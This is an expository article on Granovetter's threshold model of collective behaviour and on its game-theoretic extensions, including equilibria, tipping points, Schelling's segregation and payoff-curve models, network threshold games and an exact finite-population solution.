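# Threshold games and Granovetter's threshold model of collective behaviour

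## Granovetter's threshold model of 1978

A threshold model of collective behaviour describes people who each choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, and who join once enough others have. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does, and it varies from person to person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* to explain why two nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. Economists and game theorists have since turned his model into a threshold game, in which each player prefers to join exactly when enough other players join.

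His example starts with 100 people milling around a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each value. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window but remains the only rioter, because everyone else now needs to see at least two people rioting before joining.

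Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the level of participation at which the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. Each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows. People differ in how much they gain from rioting and how much an arrest would hurt them, so some need more safety than others before they join. A radical with little to lose may join once 5 percent of the crowd is rioting, while a respectable citizen may wait for 80 or 90 percent. Granovetter gives people who would never riot a threshold of 100 percent.

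A person's threshold depends on the situation. It can differ from one riot to the next, and the arrival of the police can change it during a riot. Having a threshold also does not mean that other people are the main influence on what someone does. In Granovetter's example of umbrellas in a shower, a person in poor health who is wearing a dry-clean-only suit has strong private reasons to open an umbrella, and therefore has a low threshold for doing so.

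Granovetter used riots as an illustration, but he meant the model to apply to any choice between two options whose costs or benefits depend on how many others choose the same way. Women in Korean villages may wait to use birth control until some proportion of their neighbours do. Workers considering a strike watch how many others have committed themselves, since it is risky to be one of only a few strikers, and he expects teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. Voters may hold back from a candidate until enough others support them, partly to avoid wasting a vote. His other examples include people staying at a boring lecture because too few others have left, the spread of rumours, migration and going to college.

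### The recursion

To get from thresholds to an outcome, write F(x) for the share of the crowd whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) for the share that has joined by time t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The participants in each period are exactly the people whose thresholds are at or below the share of the group that participated in the previous period. If 60 percent of a crowd is rioting after two periods, the share rioting after three is the share with a threshold of 60 percent or less.

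Both crowds start with nobody rioting. In the first, the uniform crowd, F(0) is 1 percent, F(1 percent) is 2 percent and F(2 percent) is 3 percent, so the riot gains one person per step for a hundred steps. In the gapped crowd, F(0) is also 1 percent, but F(1 percent) is still 1 percent, so the riot stops growing. Most crowds would grow in larger steps than either of these. In one invented crowd, 10 percent of people have a threshold of 0, 20 percent have a threshold of 10 percent, 30 percent have a threshold of 25 percent, and the remaining 40 percent have a threshold of 70 percent.

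| Step | Uniform crowd | Gapped crowd | Lumpy crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 60% |
| Final | 100% | 1% | 60% |

The lumpy crowd stops ten percentage points short of the level at which everyone else would have come in.

The process always stops. F never falls as participation rises, so when participation starts from zero it never drops from one step to the next, and a finite crowd can only grow so many times. Granovetter calls the level at which it stops the equilibrium, and it satisfies F(r) = r. Strictly, the recursion compares a rioter's threshold with a total that includes that rioter, but this makes no difference on a climb from zero, because everyone who joins does so when enough others are already in. The equilibrium can also be found by plotting F with the diagonal on which the two axes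 are equal. Starting from the present level of participation, one moves up to the curve, then across to the diagonal, and repeats until the steps shrink to nothing. Kearns (2015), in *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, teaches the same procedure with expected attendance at an event on one axis and actual attendance on the other.

### Reading people off outcomes

Granovetter's main conclusion is that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The uniform and gapped crowds share 99 of their 100 people, and their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. But a newspaper would describe the uniform crowd as a mob of radicals and the gapped crowd as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

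Because F(r) = r at equilibrium, an observer who sees a riot settle at one person in 100 can infer that the other 99 people have thresholds above one. The observer cannot tell whether they needed two rioters or ninety-nine.

No real crowd has exactly one person at each threshold, so Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25, and varies only the standard deviation. While the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the final number of rioters stays small, rising gradually to about six. Just above 12.2 the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100, and it declines slowly towards 50 as the standard deviation increases further. The mean threshold is the same throughout, but a wider spread puts more people at the low end, and above the critical value there are enough of them to keep the riot growing past the point where it would otherwise stall.

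Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that in some city 1 percent of the population has each threshold from 0 to 99 percent, and that crowds of 100 form at random. With probability 0.37 a crowd contains no instigator. With probability 0.14 it contains a single instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. About half of all crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, although everyone in the city would riot if the whole population gathered in one place. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting. These deductions prove that inferring people's dispositions from a crowd's behaviour can go badly wrong, but they do not establish how often it does so in real crowds.

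Shared behaviour is an equally poor guide to shared values. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing was right or even particularly want to do it. Once others had joined in, though, a boy who held back lost standing in the group, so he could have a low threshold for stealing even though he disapproved of it.

### Where the idea came from

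Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, developed a closely related model in 1954. He asked whether a pollster can publish an election forecast that comes true even though voters react to it, some by backing the predicted winner and others by siding with the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate his argument with a graph of R(y), the vote that results when the published forecast is y. If R is continuous, its graph must touch the diagonal as it crosses a square from left to right, and at that point the forecast equals the vote. This is the same condition as F(r) = r in Granovetter's model. Simon's argument requires continuity because underdog voters can make R fall as the forecast rises. Granovetter's F can jump, but it never falls, which is enough to guarantee a fixed point.

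Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Simon's pollster must know how far the public will believe a forecast in order to find the right one, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever discovering it. In the threshold model, people react to the participation they see, and the crowd reaches a solution without anyone having to calculate it.

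Granovetter took the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) gives each resident of a neighbourhood a limit on the ratio of the other colour to their own, and residents leave when the ratio exceeds their limit. The first worked case has 100 white and 50 Black residents. The median resident of either colour accepts equal numbers, the most tolerant accept being outnumbered two to one, and the least tolerant accept nobody of the other colour. Twenty-five of the more tolerant residents from each group could live together contentedly, but that mixture attracts newcomers, and eventually more of one colour arrive than of the other. The least tolerant members of the outnumbered group then leave, which makes the ratio worse for the next least tolerant. The only stable outcomes are an all-white neighbourhood and an all-Black one.

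Granovetter acknowledges in a footnote that he adapted the idea of a threshold from these models, in which the thresholds are for leaving. Schelling also anticipated Granovetter's warning about dispositions, concluding that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns.

Schelling also studied two-way choices in general. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, examined choices such as whether to wear a helmet when the other players do not, mostly assuming that everybody has the same payoffs. His 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* used "critical mass" for activities that keep going only if enough people take part, such as faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball and applause. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of this literature, finds that Schelling's and Granovetter's 1978 works differ in their starting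 point. Schelling drew smooth distributions and asked which levels of participation could sustain themselves, often finding several. Granovetter started from zero participation and followed the process upward, which led him to the sudden jumps that a slight change in a crowd's composition can cause.

### Players, payoffs and neighbours

Granovetter preferred thresholds to game theory, which he thought dealt poorly with people who differ and who decide one after another. The vocabulary of games is still useful, and one of Schelling's examples illustrates most of it. People sit in a circle, each with a 60-watt reading lamp. Reading takes 100 watts, and a neighbour's lamp counts for half as much as one's own.

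The people are the players, and each can have their lamp on or off. A player's payoff is a number for how well they do given everyone's actions. Suppose being able to read adds 3 to the payoff and burning a lamp subtracts 1. If both neighbours' lamps are on, a player who switches on has 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 watts, can read, and gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one neighbour's lamp is on, the player has 90 watts, which is too few to read, and gets −1. Leaving the lamp off always gives 0, since even two neighbours' lamps provide only 60 watts.

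A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here, the best response is to switch on if both neighbours have and to stay dark otherwise, so every player has a threshold of 2.

In an equilibrium every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody can gain by switching alone. The circle has two equilibria, all lamps on and all lamps off. A partly lit circle is not an equilibrium, because some lit player sits next to a dark one and would do better to switch off. Everybody is worse off with all lamps off than with all lamps on, but no player can gain by being the only one to switch on. Kearns gives the everyday example of holiday cards, which he says everybody hates but people send to those they expect to send one back. Equilibrium is a broader concept than Granovetter's resting level, which is only the equilibrium that a crowd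 reaches when it starts with no rioters. The gapped crowd, for example, has another equilibrium in which all 100 people riot.

Actions are strategic complements when joining becomes more attractive to a player as more others join. Rioting is an example, since each extra rioter lowers everyone else's risk of arrest. Going to a beach that people like only when it is empty has the opposite property.

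Computer scientists also use the name "threshold game" for a class of congestion games, in which players compete for shared resources whose payoff to each user falls as more players use them. Two other types of game also involve thresholds. In threshold public-goods games, a group gets a benefit only if its contributions reach a set total. In weighted voting games, a coalition wins once its votes reach a quota.

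A network describes who affects whom, and a player's neighbours are the players directly linked to them. In the lamp circle everyone has two neighbours. If the same people sit in a line, the two at the ends have only one neighbour each, so they can never reach 100 watts, and they switch off. The people next to them then have only one lit neighbour and switch off too, and the whole line goes dark from the ends inward. This happens because the threshold is absolute: each player needs two lit neighbours. If the threshold were fractional, a share of each player's neighbours, the line could stay lit even if everyone needed all their neighbours to be lit, because the end players would need only one.

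Granovetter added a simple social network to his model by counting friends double. A man with a threshold of 50 percent, in a crowd of 100 of whom 48 are rioting, stays out if they are all strangers. But if he knows 20 of the people there and 15 of those are rioting, he perceives 30 + 33 = 63 rioters out of a weighted total of 120, which is 52.5 percent, and he joins. Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth ran simulations that scattered such friendships at random over the two crowds. The gapped crowd changed little and rarely got past five or ten rioters. The uniform crowd, which has a riot of 100 without friendships, most commonly ended with a single rioter under most of the settings tried.

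## From thresholds to payoffs

Granovetter shared game theory's assumption that people act rationally and know their situation, but he objected to how it handled players who differ and players who decide in turn. He illustrated these objections with two earlier attempts to treat crowds as games. The psychologist Roger Brown had treated the stampede from a burning theatre as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by choosing selfishly whatever the other does, although both do better if neither chooses selfishly than if both do. Brown reduced the theatre to a two-player game by having each person play against everybody else taken together, which works only if everybody has the same preferences. The sociologist Richard Berk allowed two types of people in a riot, militants and moderates, which already complicated his analysis. Because Berk's players decided simultaneously,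 he also had to explain a riot by what the crowd had come to expect before anyone acted, so his model could not show people joining because others already had.

A payoff matrix lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a crowd of 100 where each person has two possible actions, the matrix needs 2^100 numbers per person, or about 10^30. Granovetter replaced these with one threshold per person. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that only the number of others who join matters, not who they are. A person's payoffs then depend on their own choice and a count from 0 to 99, so 200 numbers describe them, and the threshold reduces those to one.

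Granovetter conceded that replacing payoffs with thresholds loses information about which outcome each person likes best and whether another outcome would suit everyone better. People who join when participation reaches their threshold are doing the best they can at that moment, but the resulting equilibrium "may or may not maximize anyone's overall utility". Later writers restored the payoffs and let players differ as much as they do in his model.

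### The definition

Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024), in *Network Threshold Games*, give a general definition. Each of n players chooses to join or to stay out. A number G_ij, which is zero or positive, measures how much player j's action matters to player i, and j is a neighbour of i if that number is above zero. The influence can run one way, as when an employee watches a manager who does not watch back. Write S_i for the weighted number of i's neighbours who join, which is the sum of G_ij over every other player j who joins. The game is a threshold game if each player i has a number k_i such that joining pays i at least as much as staying out exactly when

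S_i ≥ k_i.

If S_i equals k_i the player is indifferent, and Granovetter's rule has such a player join.

Granovetter's model is the case in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour with a weight of 1, so S_i is the number of others who have joined. His version with friendships also fits, with a weight of 2 for each friend. The man with a threshold of 50 percent and 20 friends in the crowd then has a k_i of 60.

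The model requires only that a person's net benefit of joining, meaning the payoff from joining minus the payoff from staying out, cross zero no more than once as the riot grows. Granovetter plotted this net benefit for a person with a threshold of 38 percent and deliberately drew a curve with ups and downs. Beyond 38 percent, each extra rioter may make joining more or less attractive, as long as joining remains better than staying out. With strategic complements, the net benefit only rises as more people join, so it cannot cross zero twice. A cautious person who joins at 50 percent but leaves above 90 percent, for fear of official reprisals, has two crossing points, so no single threshold describes their behaviour.

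Some people's curves never cross zero. If joining is always worthwhile, k_i is zero or negative, and if it never is, k_i is larger than the combined weight of all i's neighbours. Granovetter gives people who never riot a threshold of 100 percent. This works because he measures shares of the whole crowd, including the person deciding, so that person would have to have joined already for the threshold to be met. If the share covers only the other people, someone with a threshold of 100 percent joins once everyone else has.

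Pęski (2024), in *Random Utility Coordination Games on Networks*, gives mask-wearing after the Covid pandemic as an example. Some people wear masks to protect themselves or others, some refuse because of inconvenience or personal beliefs, and many are influenced by how many people around them wear one. In one of his numerical examples, 30 percent of people always join, 30 percent never do, and 40 percent join if at least 55 percent of their neighbours do. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) includes "stubborn" agents, who ignore the other players, alongside conformists and rebels.

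People who always join can start a cascade. If every k_i is positive, it is an equilibrium for nobody to join, and a modeller studying how an action spreads has to pick the first participants by hand. Langtry and colleagues point out that allowing negative thresholds removes this step, because the players' preferences then determine who starts.

### Deriving thresholds from payoffs

The riot gives a first example of deriving thresholds from payoffs. Suppose the police will arrest ten rioters, picked at random, and that a person gains g from rioting but loses a larger amount L if arrested. If m others riot, and there are at least ten rioters in all, the person's chance of arrest is 10/(m + 1). Joining is worthwhile when g ≥ 10L/(m + 1), or m ≥ 10L/g − 1. If L is five times g, the person's threshold is 49. If reinforcements allow the police to arrest twenty people, the threshold rises to 99.

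The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to g, so a committed radical with a career to lose can have the same threshold as someone who is mildly tempted and would not much mind a night in a cell. Granovetter had this in mind when he linked equal thresholds to the expression "strange bedfellows".

The literature on networks usually starts from coordination games, in which players want to match their neighbours. In the game of Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, each player picks black or white and plays that colour against every neighbour. Player i gets q_i for each neighbour matched on white, 1 − q_i for each neighbour matched on black, and nothing for a mismatch. Treat black as joining, and suppose that m of i's d_i neighbours have joined. Then:

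- Joining pays (1 − q_i)m.
- Staying out pays q_i(d_i − m).
- Joining pays at least as much when (1 − q_i)m ≥ q_i(d_i − m).
- Adding q_i m to both sides gives m ≥ q_i d_i.

The payoff q_i is also the threshold, as a share of neighbours. With q_i = 0.3 and ten neighbours, the threshold is three. When three neighbours have joined, both actions have a payoff of 2.1. When four have joined, the payoff is 2.8 for joining and 1.8 for staying out. Adam and colleagues break ties in favour of white (staying out), so their player joins only when more than three neighbours have.

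The payoffs need not add up to 1. In *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks*, Rendsvig (2017) lets players earn x for matching on the new behaviour and y for matching on the old one, and the same steps give a threshold of y/(x + y). Payoffs of 7 and 3 therefore give the same threshold, 0.3, as payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3.

Pęski uses a simpler payoff. A player who joins gets a_j − t_i from each neighbour j, where a_j is 1 if j joins and 0 otherwise.

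- Staying out pays 0.
- Joining pays m − t_i d_i.
- Joining pays at least as much when m/d_i ≥ t_i.

This looks like a special case, but it represents the choices in any two-action coordination game. Take any such game and compare joining with staying out against a single neighbour. If the neighbour has joined, joining brings some gain, and if the neighbour has stayed out, it brings some loss. When a share β of neighbours have joined, the average net benefit is β × gain − (1 − β) × loss, which is zero at β = loss/(gain + loss). That fraction is the threshold. (The footnote in which Pęski states this result has the numerator with the opposite sign, which would turn his own t_i into −t_i.)

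The last derivation begins with a game in which players choose how much to do rather than whether to do it. The economist Coralio Ballester and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and its payoff is

a_i x_i − ½c_i x_i² + φ_i x_i S_i,

where x_i is player i's level of activity and S_i is the weighted total of the neighbours' activity. The number a_i measures what i gets from being active, c_i how steeply the cost of activity rises, and φ_i how much the neighbours' activity adds. Langtry and colleagues restrict x_i to 0 or 1.

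- Staying out pays 0.
- Joining pays a_i − c_i/2 + φ_i S_i.
- Joining pays at least as much when φ_i S_i ≥ c_i/2 − a_i.
- Dividing by φ_i gives S_i ≥ (c_i − 2a_i)/(2φ_i), and the right-hand side is k_i.

With a_i = 1, c_i = 8 and φ_i = 1.5, a lone participant loses 3 and each participating neighbour adds 1.5 to the payoff, so the threshold is 2. If a_i rises to 5, the threshold falls to −2/3 and the player joins regardless of the others. Langtry and colleagues compare the restriction to two actions to making a good indivisible. In the original game, a player does slightly more when neighbours do slightly more, whereas with two actions the player does not change action until S_i passes k_i, and then switches. They add that other games with continuous actions also become threshold games when players have only two choices, provided that players care about the total of their neighbours' actions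 and that actions are strategic complements.

### Numbers or shares

The derivations lead to two kinds of threshold. In the games of Adam and colleagues and of Pęski, the threshold is fractional because a player who joins incurs a cost on every link. Each neighbour who stays out means a missed match or an unrewarded t_i, so a player with more neighbours needs more participants. In the linear-quadratic game, the player incurs the cost of joining only once and a neighbour who stays out has no effect on the payoff, so the threshold is an absolute number.

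Suppose a player has four neighbours, two of whom have joined, and then gains a fifth who has not. If the player's threshold is two neighbours, the player keeps participating. If it is half of all neighbours, the player drops out, because only 40 percent have now joined. When everyone watches everyone, the two kinds of threshold are equivalent because all players have the same number of others to watch, and Granovetter treats numbers and proportions as interchangeable.

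According to Langtry and colleagues, research on networks split between fractional and absolute thresholds. Work on contagion mostly uses fractions, following a 2000 paper by the economist Stephen Morris. A smaller branch uses absolute numbers to study adoption, following a 2017 paper by Julien Gagnon and Sanjeev Goyal. Both branches usually gave every player the same threshold. The general definition covers both, since k_i can equal a common number k or a common share q of i's total link weight.

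### What thresholds leave out

Two games are best-response equivalent if every player has the same best responses in both, whatever the others do. The games then have the same equilibria, and players who keep switching to their best responses behave the same way in both. Threshold games with the same network and the same thresholds are always best-response equivalent. Langtry and colleagues use this to rescale each player's links so that everyone's threshold is 1. Equivalent games can still differ completely in how well off they leave the players, as two small examples show.

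| What the two players do | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both join | 2 each | 1 each |
| Neither joins | 1 each | 2 each |
| Only one joins | 0 each | 0 each |

In both games, a player gets something by making the same choice as their partner and nothing otherwise. Each player's threshold is therefore one other player, and the two equilibria are that both join and that neither does. The games have the same thresholds, even though the players are better off if both join in game A and if neither joins in game B.

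Matza's delinquent boys, most of whom disapproved of stealing but joined in to keep their standing, resemble the players in game B. Two boys who loved stealing together would be playing game A. An observer who knew only the thresholds would make the same predictions in both cases. Granovetter notes that we know the outcome was bad for most of Matza's boys only because Matza interviewed them. He supposes that their thresholds would have been even lower if they had seen nothing wrong with stealing, but nobody could infer their disapproval from the thresholds alone.

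Games A and B share a threshold only because each player has a single neighbour. Rendsvig's formula gives 1/3 for game A and 2/3 for game B, so a player with three neighbours would need one participant in A and two in B. The games of Adam and colleagues and of Pęski illustrate the same point on any network, because the net benefit of joining is m − q_i d_i in both games when q_i equals t_i.

Suppose everyone has ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.7. In Adam and colleagues' game, each player gets 7 if nobody joins and 3 if everybody does. In Pęski's game, each gets 0 if nobody joins and 3 if everybody does. The games differ only in that Adam and colleagues' players receive an extra q_i for every neighbour who stays out. They receive it whichever action they take, so it doesn't affect their choices, but it makes the equilibrium where nobody joins better for them than the one where everybody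 does.

Judging an equilibrium requires knowing something about how other people's choices affect a player who does not change their own. In Pęski's game, a neighbour who joins never makes anyone worse off, so if one equilibrium includes all the participants of another and some more, everyone does at least as well in the larger one. In Adam and colleagues' game, every new participant makes the neighbours who stay out worse off.

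### Schelling's payoff curves

Schelling analysed payoffs of this kind in 1973, five years before Granovetter's article. He took the helmet example from a *Newsweek* report on hockey, in which a player who didn't wear a helmet said that this was foolish and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

In the basic version everyone has the same payoffs, and only the number of people making each choice matters. Schelling draws one curve for the payoff from joining and another for the payoff from staying out, both against the number of others who join. The gap between the curves shows how a person's choice affects their own payoff, which he calls the internality. The slopes show how it affects other people, which he calls the externality. A threshold gives only the number of other joiners at which the gap changes sign.

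Suppose, in a population of 101, that staying out pays 0.1m and joining pays 0.25m − 6 when m others join.

| Others who join | Staying out pays | Joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |

The curves cross at 40, so everyone has a threshold of 40, and everyone joining and nobody joining are both equilibria. Schelling noticed that a group too small to make the others want to join can still benefit its members. If 31 people agree to join, each sees 30 others joining and gets 1.5, compared with 0 if nobody joined. But each member would get 3 by leaving, so the group needs a way to hold its members to the agreement. Once the group is large enough, it no longer needs this, and the remaining people want to join.

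Schelling concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a game of this type with too few players. If the payoffs stay the same but the population falls to 31, everybody prefers to stay out whatever the others do, although each would get 1.5 if all 31 joined. With 20 people, even full participation pays each person −1.25, so the dilemma disappears too. The threshold is 40 in both populations and correctly predicts that nobody will join. Only the payoffs show that the 31 people would benefit from an enforceable contract and that the 20 would not.

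He also draws curves that slope in opposite directions, so that each new participant helps those who have joined and hurts those who have not. There are again two equilibria, but either can be the better one, as in games A and B. In his curves for daylight saving, both payoffs are U-shaped. People do well if everybody else uses the same clock, even if it differs from their own, and worst if the others are divided. This is still a threshold game, since each person prefers daylight saving once enough others use it, but the threshold does not show that a gradual change from one clock to the other would make everybody worse off along the way.

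Schelling then let people differ in their costs of joining or in how much they gain from each additional participant. In the example above, a person whose fixed cost is 9 instead of 6 has a threshold of 60. So does a person whose fixed cost is 6 but who gains 0.2 rather than 0.25 for each other participant. When all 100 others join, the first gets 16 from joining and the second gets 14. Schelling counted how many people would prefer to join at each level of participation, and plotted the result against a 45-degree line to find the equilibria. His curve is the threshold distribution F, and he recognised its limitation: "For each individual, it gives us an algebraic sign, not a number." The curve can show possible equilibria but not how much people gain or lose in total, and different sets of payoffs can produce the same curve.

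Granovetter noted in a footnote that Schelling's 1973 models had full payoffs but did not follow the order in which people chose. Schelling himself called the equilibria in his diagrams only potential ones, because he had not specified who chooses when, what people know about others' choices, or whether they can change their minds.

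## Equilibria when everyone responds to the whole crowd

Schelling's diagram shows every equilibrium of a game in which each player watches everyone else and counts them all equally, so it does not cover Granovetter's case where friends count double. In a large crowd, the equilibria are the points where the curve of F meets the 45-degree line. Where the curve is above the line, some non-participants want to join, and where it is below, some participants want to leave.

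In a small crowd, the condition for equilibrium is slightly stricter than F(r) = r, because players count only the others. When k people join, each participant sees k − 1 others and each person outside sees k. So k is an equilibrium when exactly k people have thresholds of k − 1 or less and nobody has a threshold of exactly k. The equation F(r) = r requires only that k people have thresholds of k or less. If one person has a threshold of 1 and everyone else has a threshold of 50, a riot of one satisfies the equation, but that rioter sees nobody else rioting and stops. In a large crowd, one person is such a small share of the total that the difference is negligible.

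### Stable equilibria and tipping points

Some equilibria survive a small disturbance and others do not. Take a crowd with F(r) = 3r² − 2r³, in which thresholds are most common near 50 percent and rare near 0 and 100. The curve meets the diagonal at 0, 50 and 100 percent. If exactly half the crowd joins, nobody wants to change. But if participation starts at 45 percent, it falls to 42.5, 38.9, 33.6 and on toward 0, and if it starts at 55 percent, it rises to 57.5, 61.1, 66.4 and on toward 100.

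The slope of F explains the difference. If participation is a small distance d above an equilibrium r*, then in the next period it is F(r* + d), which is approximately r* + s × d, where s is the slope of F at r*. Each period therefore multiplies the distance by about s. At 50 percent the slope is 1.5, so a gap of 5 points becomes one of about 7.5. At 0 and 100 percent the slope is zero, so small gaps close almost at once. An equilibrium is stable if the slope there is below 1 and a tipping point if it is above 1. On the diagram, the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below at a stable equilibrium, and from below to above at a tipping point.

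The slope measures how closely thresholds are packed around a given level. With a slope of 1.5, an extra 1 percent of the population taking part meets the thresholds of another 1.5 percent, more than enough to replace the first 1 percent if they drop out. With a slope of 0.5, the same increase meets the thresholds of only 0.5 percent, and the disturbance dies away.

If F is smooth, there is always a tipping point between two neighbouring stable equilibria, which is itself an equilibrium, though a crowd is unlikely to stay there. If F jumps, the tipping point need not be an equilibrium. For example, the lumpy crowd has equilibria at 60 and 100 percent, and F jumps over the diagonal at 70 percent, the last group's threshold. At 69 percent participation, people leave until 60 percent remain, but at 70 percent everyone joins.

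### The least equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, Granovetter's process stops at the smallest. Let r* be any equilibrium. Participation starts at zero, which is no higher than r*. If participation r(t) is at most r* in one period, then in the next it is F(r(t)), which is at most F(r*) = r* because F never decreases. Participation therefore never exceeds any equilibrium, so the one at which it stops must be the smallest.

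By the same argument, if everybody joins at the start and people leave when too few others remain, participation falls to the greatest equilibrium. If the upward and downward processes reach the same equilibrium, it is the only one. Otherwise, the thresholds alone do not determine which equilibrium to expect, since that also depends on where the crowd starts and what its members believe about one another.

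### The two crowds of 100

In the uniform crowd, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the only equilibrium is for everyone to join. In the gapped crowd, with thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, there are exactly two equilibria. Either one person joins or all 100 do.

To check this, suppose k people join. They must be the k people with the lowest thresholds, because any other group of k would include somebody with a threshold of k or more, who would see only k − 1 others and leave. So there is only one group to test for each k.

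| Number joining | Uniform crowd | Gapped crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person with threshold 0 joins | The person with threshold 0 joins |
| 1 | The person with threshold 1 joins | Nobody wants to change |
| 2 | The person with threshold 2 joins | The participant with threshold 2 leaves |
| k, from 3 to 99 | The person with threshold k joins | The person with threshold k joins |
| 100 | Nobody wants to change | Nobody wants to change |

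In the uniform crowd, players could also reach the riot by reasoning alone. An action is dominated if another action is better whatever the others do, counting a tie at the threshold in favour of joining. Staying out is dominated for the person with threshold 0, so we can delete it. The person with threshold 1 can then be sure of at least one other rioter, so staying out is dominated for that person too. After 100 rounds, joining is each player's only remaining action.

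In the gapped crowd, the deletion of dominated strategies stops after one round. The two people with threshold 2 can be sure of only one other rioter, so staying out may still be their best choice. Joining is not dominated for anyone either, because even the person with threshold 99 would join if all the others did.

Replacing one person therefore adds a low equilibrium and leaves the riot equilibrium in place. Granovetter's crowd ends with one rioter because it starts from zero and reaches the new equilibrium first.

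The low equilibrium is also fragile. F is flat at 1 percent, so the equilibrium is stable by the slope test, but the smallest possible disturbance in a crowd of 100 is one person. If one of the 97 people with a threshold of 3 or more breaks a window by mistake and then stops, two people are rioting for a moment, so both people with threshold 2 join. With the instigator they make three, so the person with threshold 3 joins, and the riot grows to 100.

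### Why the normal crowd jumps

Granovetter explained the sudden jump in participation in his crowd, whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25, by counting the points where the cumulative distribution F(r) meets the diagonal. For small standard deviations there are three such points. At the critical value the curve touches the diagonal once and crosses it once, and beyond that it crosses only once, near 100. Solving F(r) = r for several standard deviations shows the two lower equilibria approaching each other as the standard deviation rises to the critical value.

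| Standard deviation | Least equilibrium | Tipping point | Greatest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 100% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 12.22 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 13 | 100% | none | 100% |

As the spread of thresholds widens, the low end of the curve rises, so the least equilibrium moves up and the tipping point moves down. They merge at a standard deviation of 12.22, where the curve is tangent to the diagonal, and both disappear at any wider spread. Participation starting from zero then climbs to the riot equilibrium near 100 percent, which also exists at narrower spreads.

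Granovetter thought this mathematical account had no sociological counterpart, since nothing obvious about a crowd changes at the critical value. The slope suggests a partial one, because when about 6 percent of this crowd is rioting, each new rioter brings in about one more. A very small surplus or shortage of willing people therefore decides whether the riot continues.

With a standard deviation of 12.3, the curve clears the diagonal by only about 0.12 percentage points at the narrowest point, or about an eighth of a person in a crowd of 100. A real crowd of that size has a whole number of people at each threshold, so it can easily stall there even though the smooth curve leads to a full riot.

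### Crowds drawn at random

Sampling matters in the same way in Granovetter's city with uniform thresholds. He calculated that a random crowd of 100 has a 0.37 chance of no rioters and a 0.14 chance of exactly one, so the chance of at most one is 0.51. He used the same idea to reinterpret the sociologist Seymour Spilerman's finding that the absolute size of an American city's Black population was by far the best predictor of the number and severity of its racial disorders from 1961 to 1968. Spilerman argued that being prone to disorder was a personal attribute, so a larger population contained more people who had it.

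Granovetter pointed out that chance could produce the same correlation. Suppose a crowd that forms after an incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot in every city. A small city with one incident then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a larger city with ten incidents has a 35 percent chance. He offered this as a possible mechanism and did not test it against Spilerman's data.

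Large riots can also consist of many small ones. Granovetter cites a study of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles by Margaret Stark and colleagues, who counted more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. If each cluster is a separate random draw of people, some will grow and others will stall. When people move out of a busy cluster, participation can fall below the thresholds of those who stay, and the cluster then unravels. Granovetter suspected that for some threshold distributions a little movement between clusters would therefore have more effect than a lot, but he had not worked out the mathematics.

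### The exact solution for a finite crowd

Granovetter's calculation covers only the smallest outcomes. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, derived the probability of every possible outcome. His crowd has N people, one of whom always joins, while the others draw their thresholds independently from F. The probability that exactly k people end up joining is

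P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q_k × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k).

C(N − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the k − 1 people who follow the instigator. Q_k is the probability that the members of such a group can join one after another without a break. The last factor is the probability that the remaining N − k people all have thresholds above k/N.

Q_k takes the most work. Q_1 is 1 because the instigator always joins, and Q_2 is F(1/N) because a single follower must respond to the instigator alone. For larger groups, imagine running the process among only those k people. It must stop at some size from 1 to k, so the probabilities of all these sizes add up to 1. Subtracting the probabilities of stopping early leaves

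Q_k = 1 − Σ C(k − 1, j − 1) × Q_j × [1 − F(j/N)]^(k − j),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k − 1.

For uniform thresholds this simplifies to Q_k = k^(k − 2)/N^(k − 1). In a crowd of 100 drawn at random from this distribution, the instigator stays alone with probability 0.37, about 12 people join on average, and everybody joins with probability exactly 1/100. Granovetter's uniform crowd, by contrast, always riots in full. In larger crowds the average share who join is approximately √(π/(2N)), or 1.25 percent for 10,000 people.

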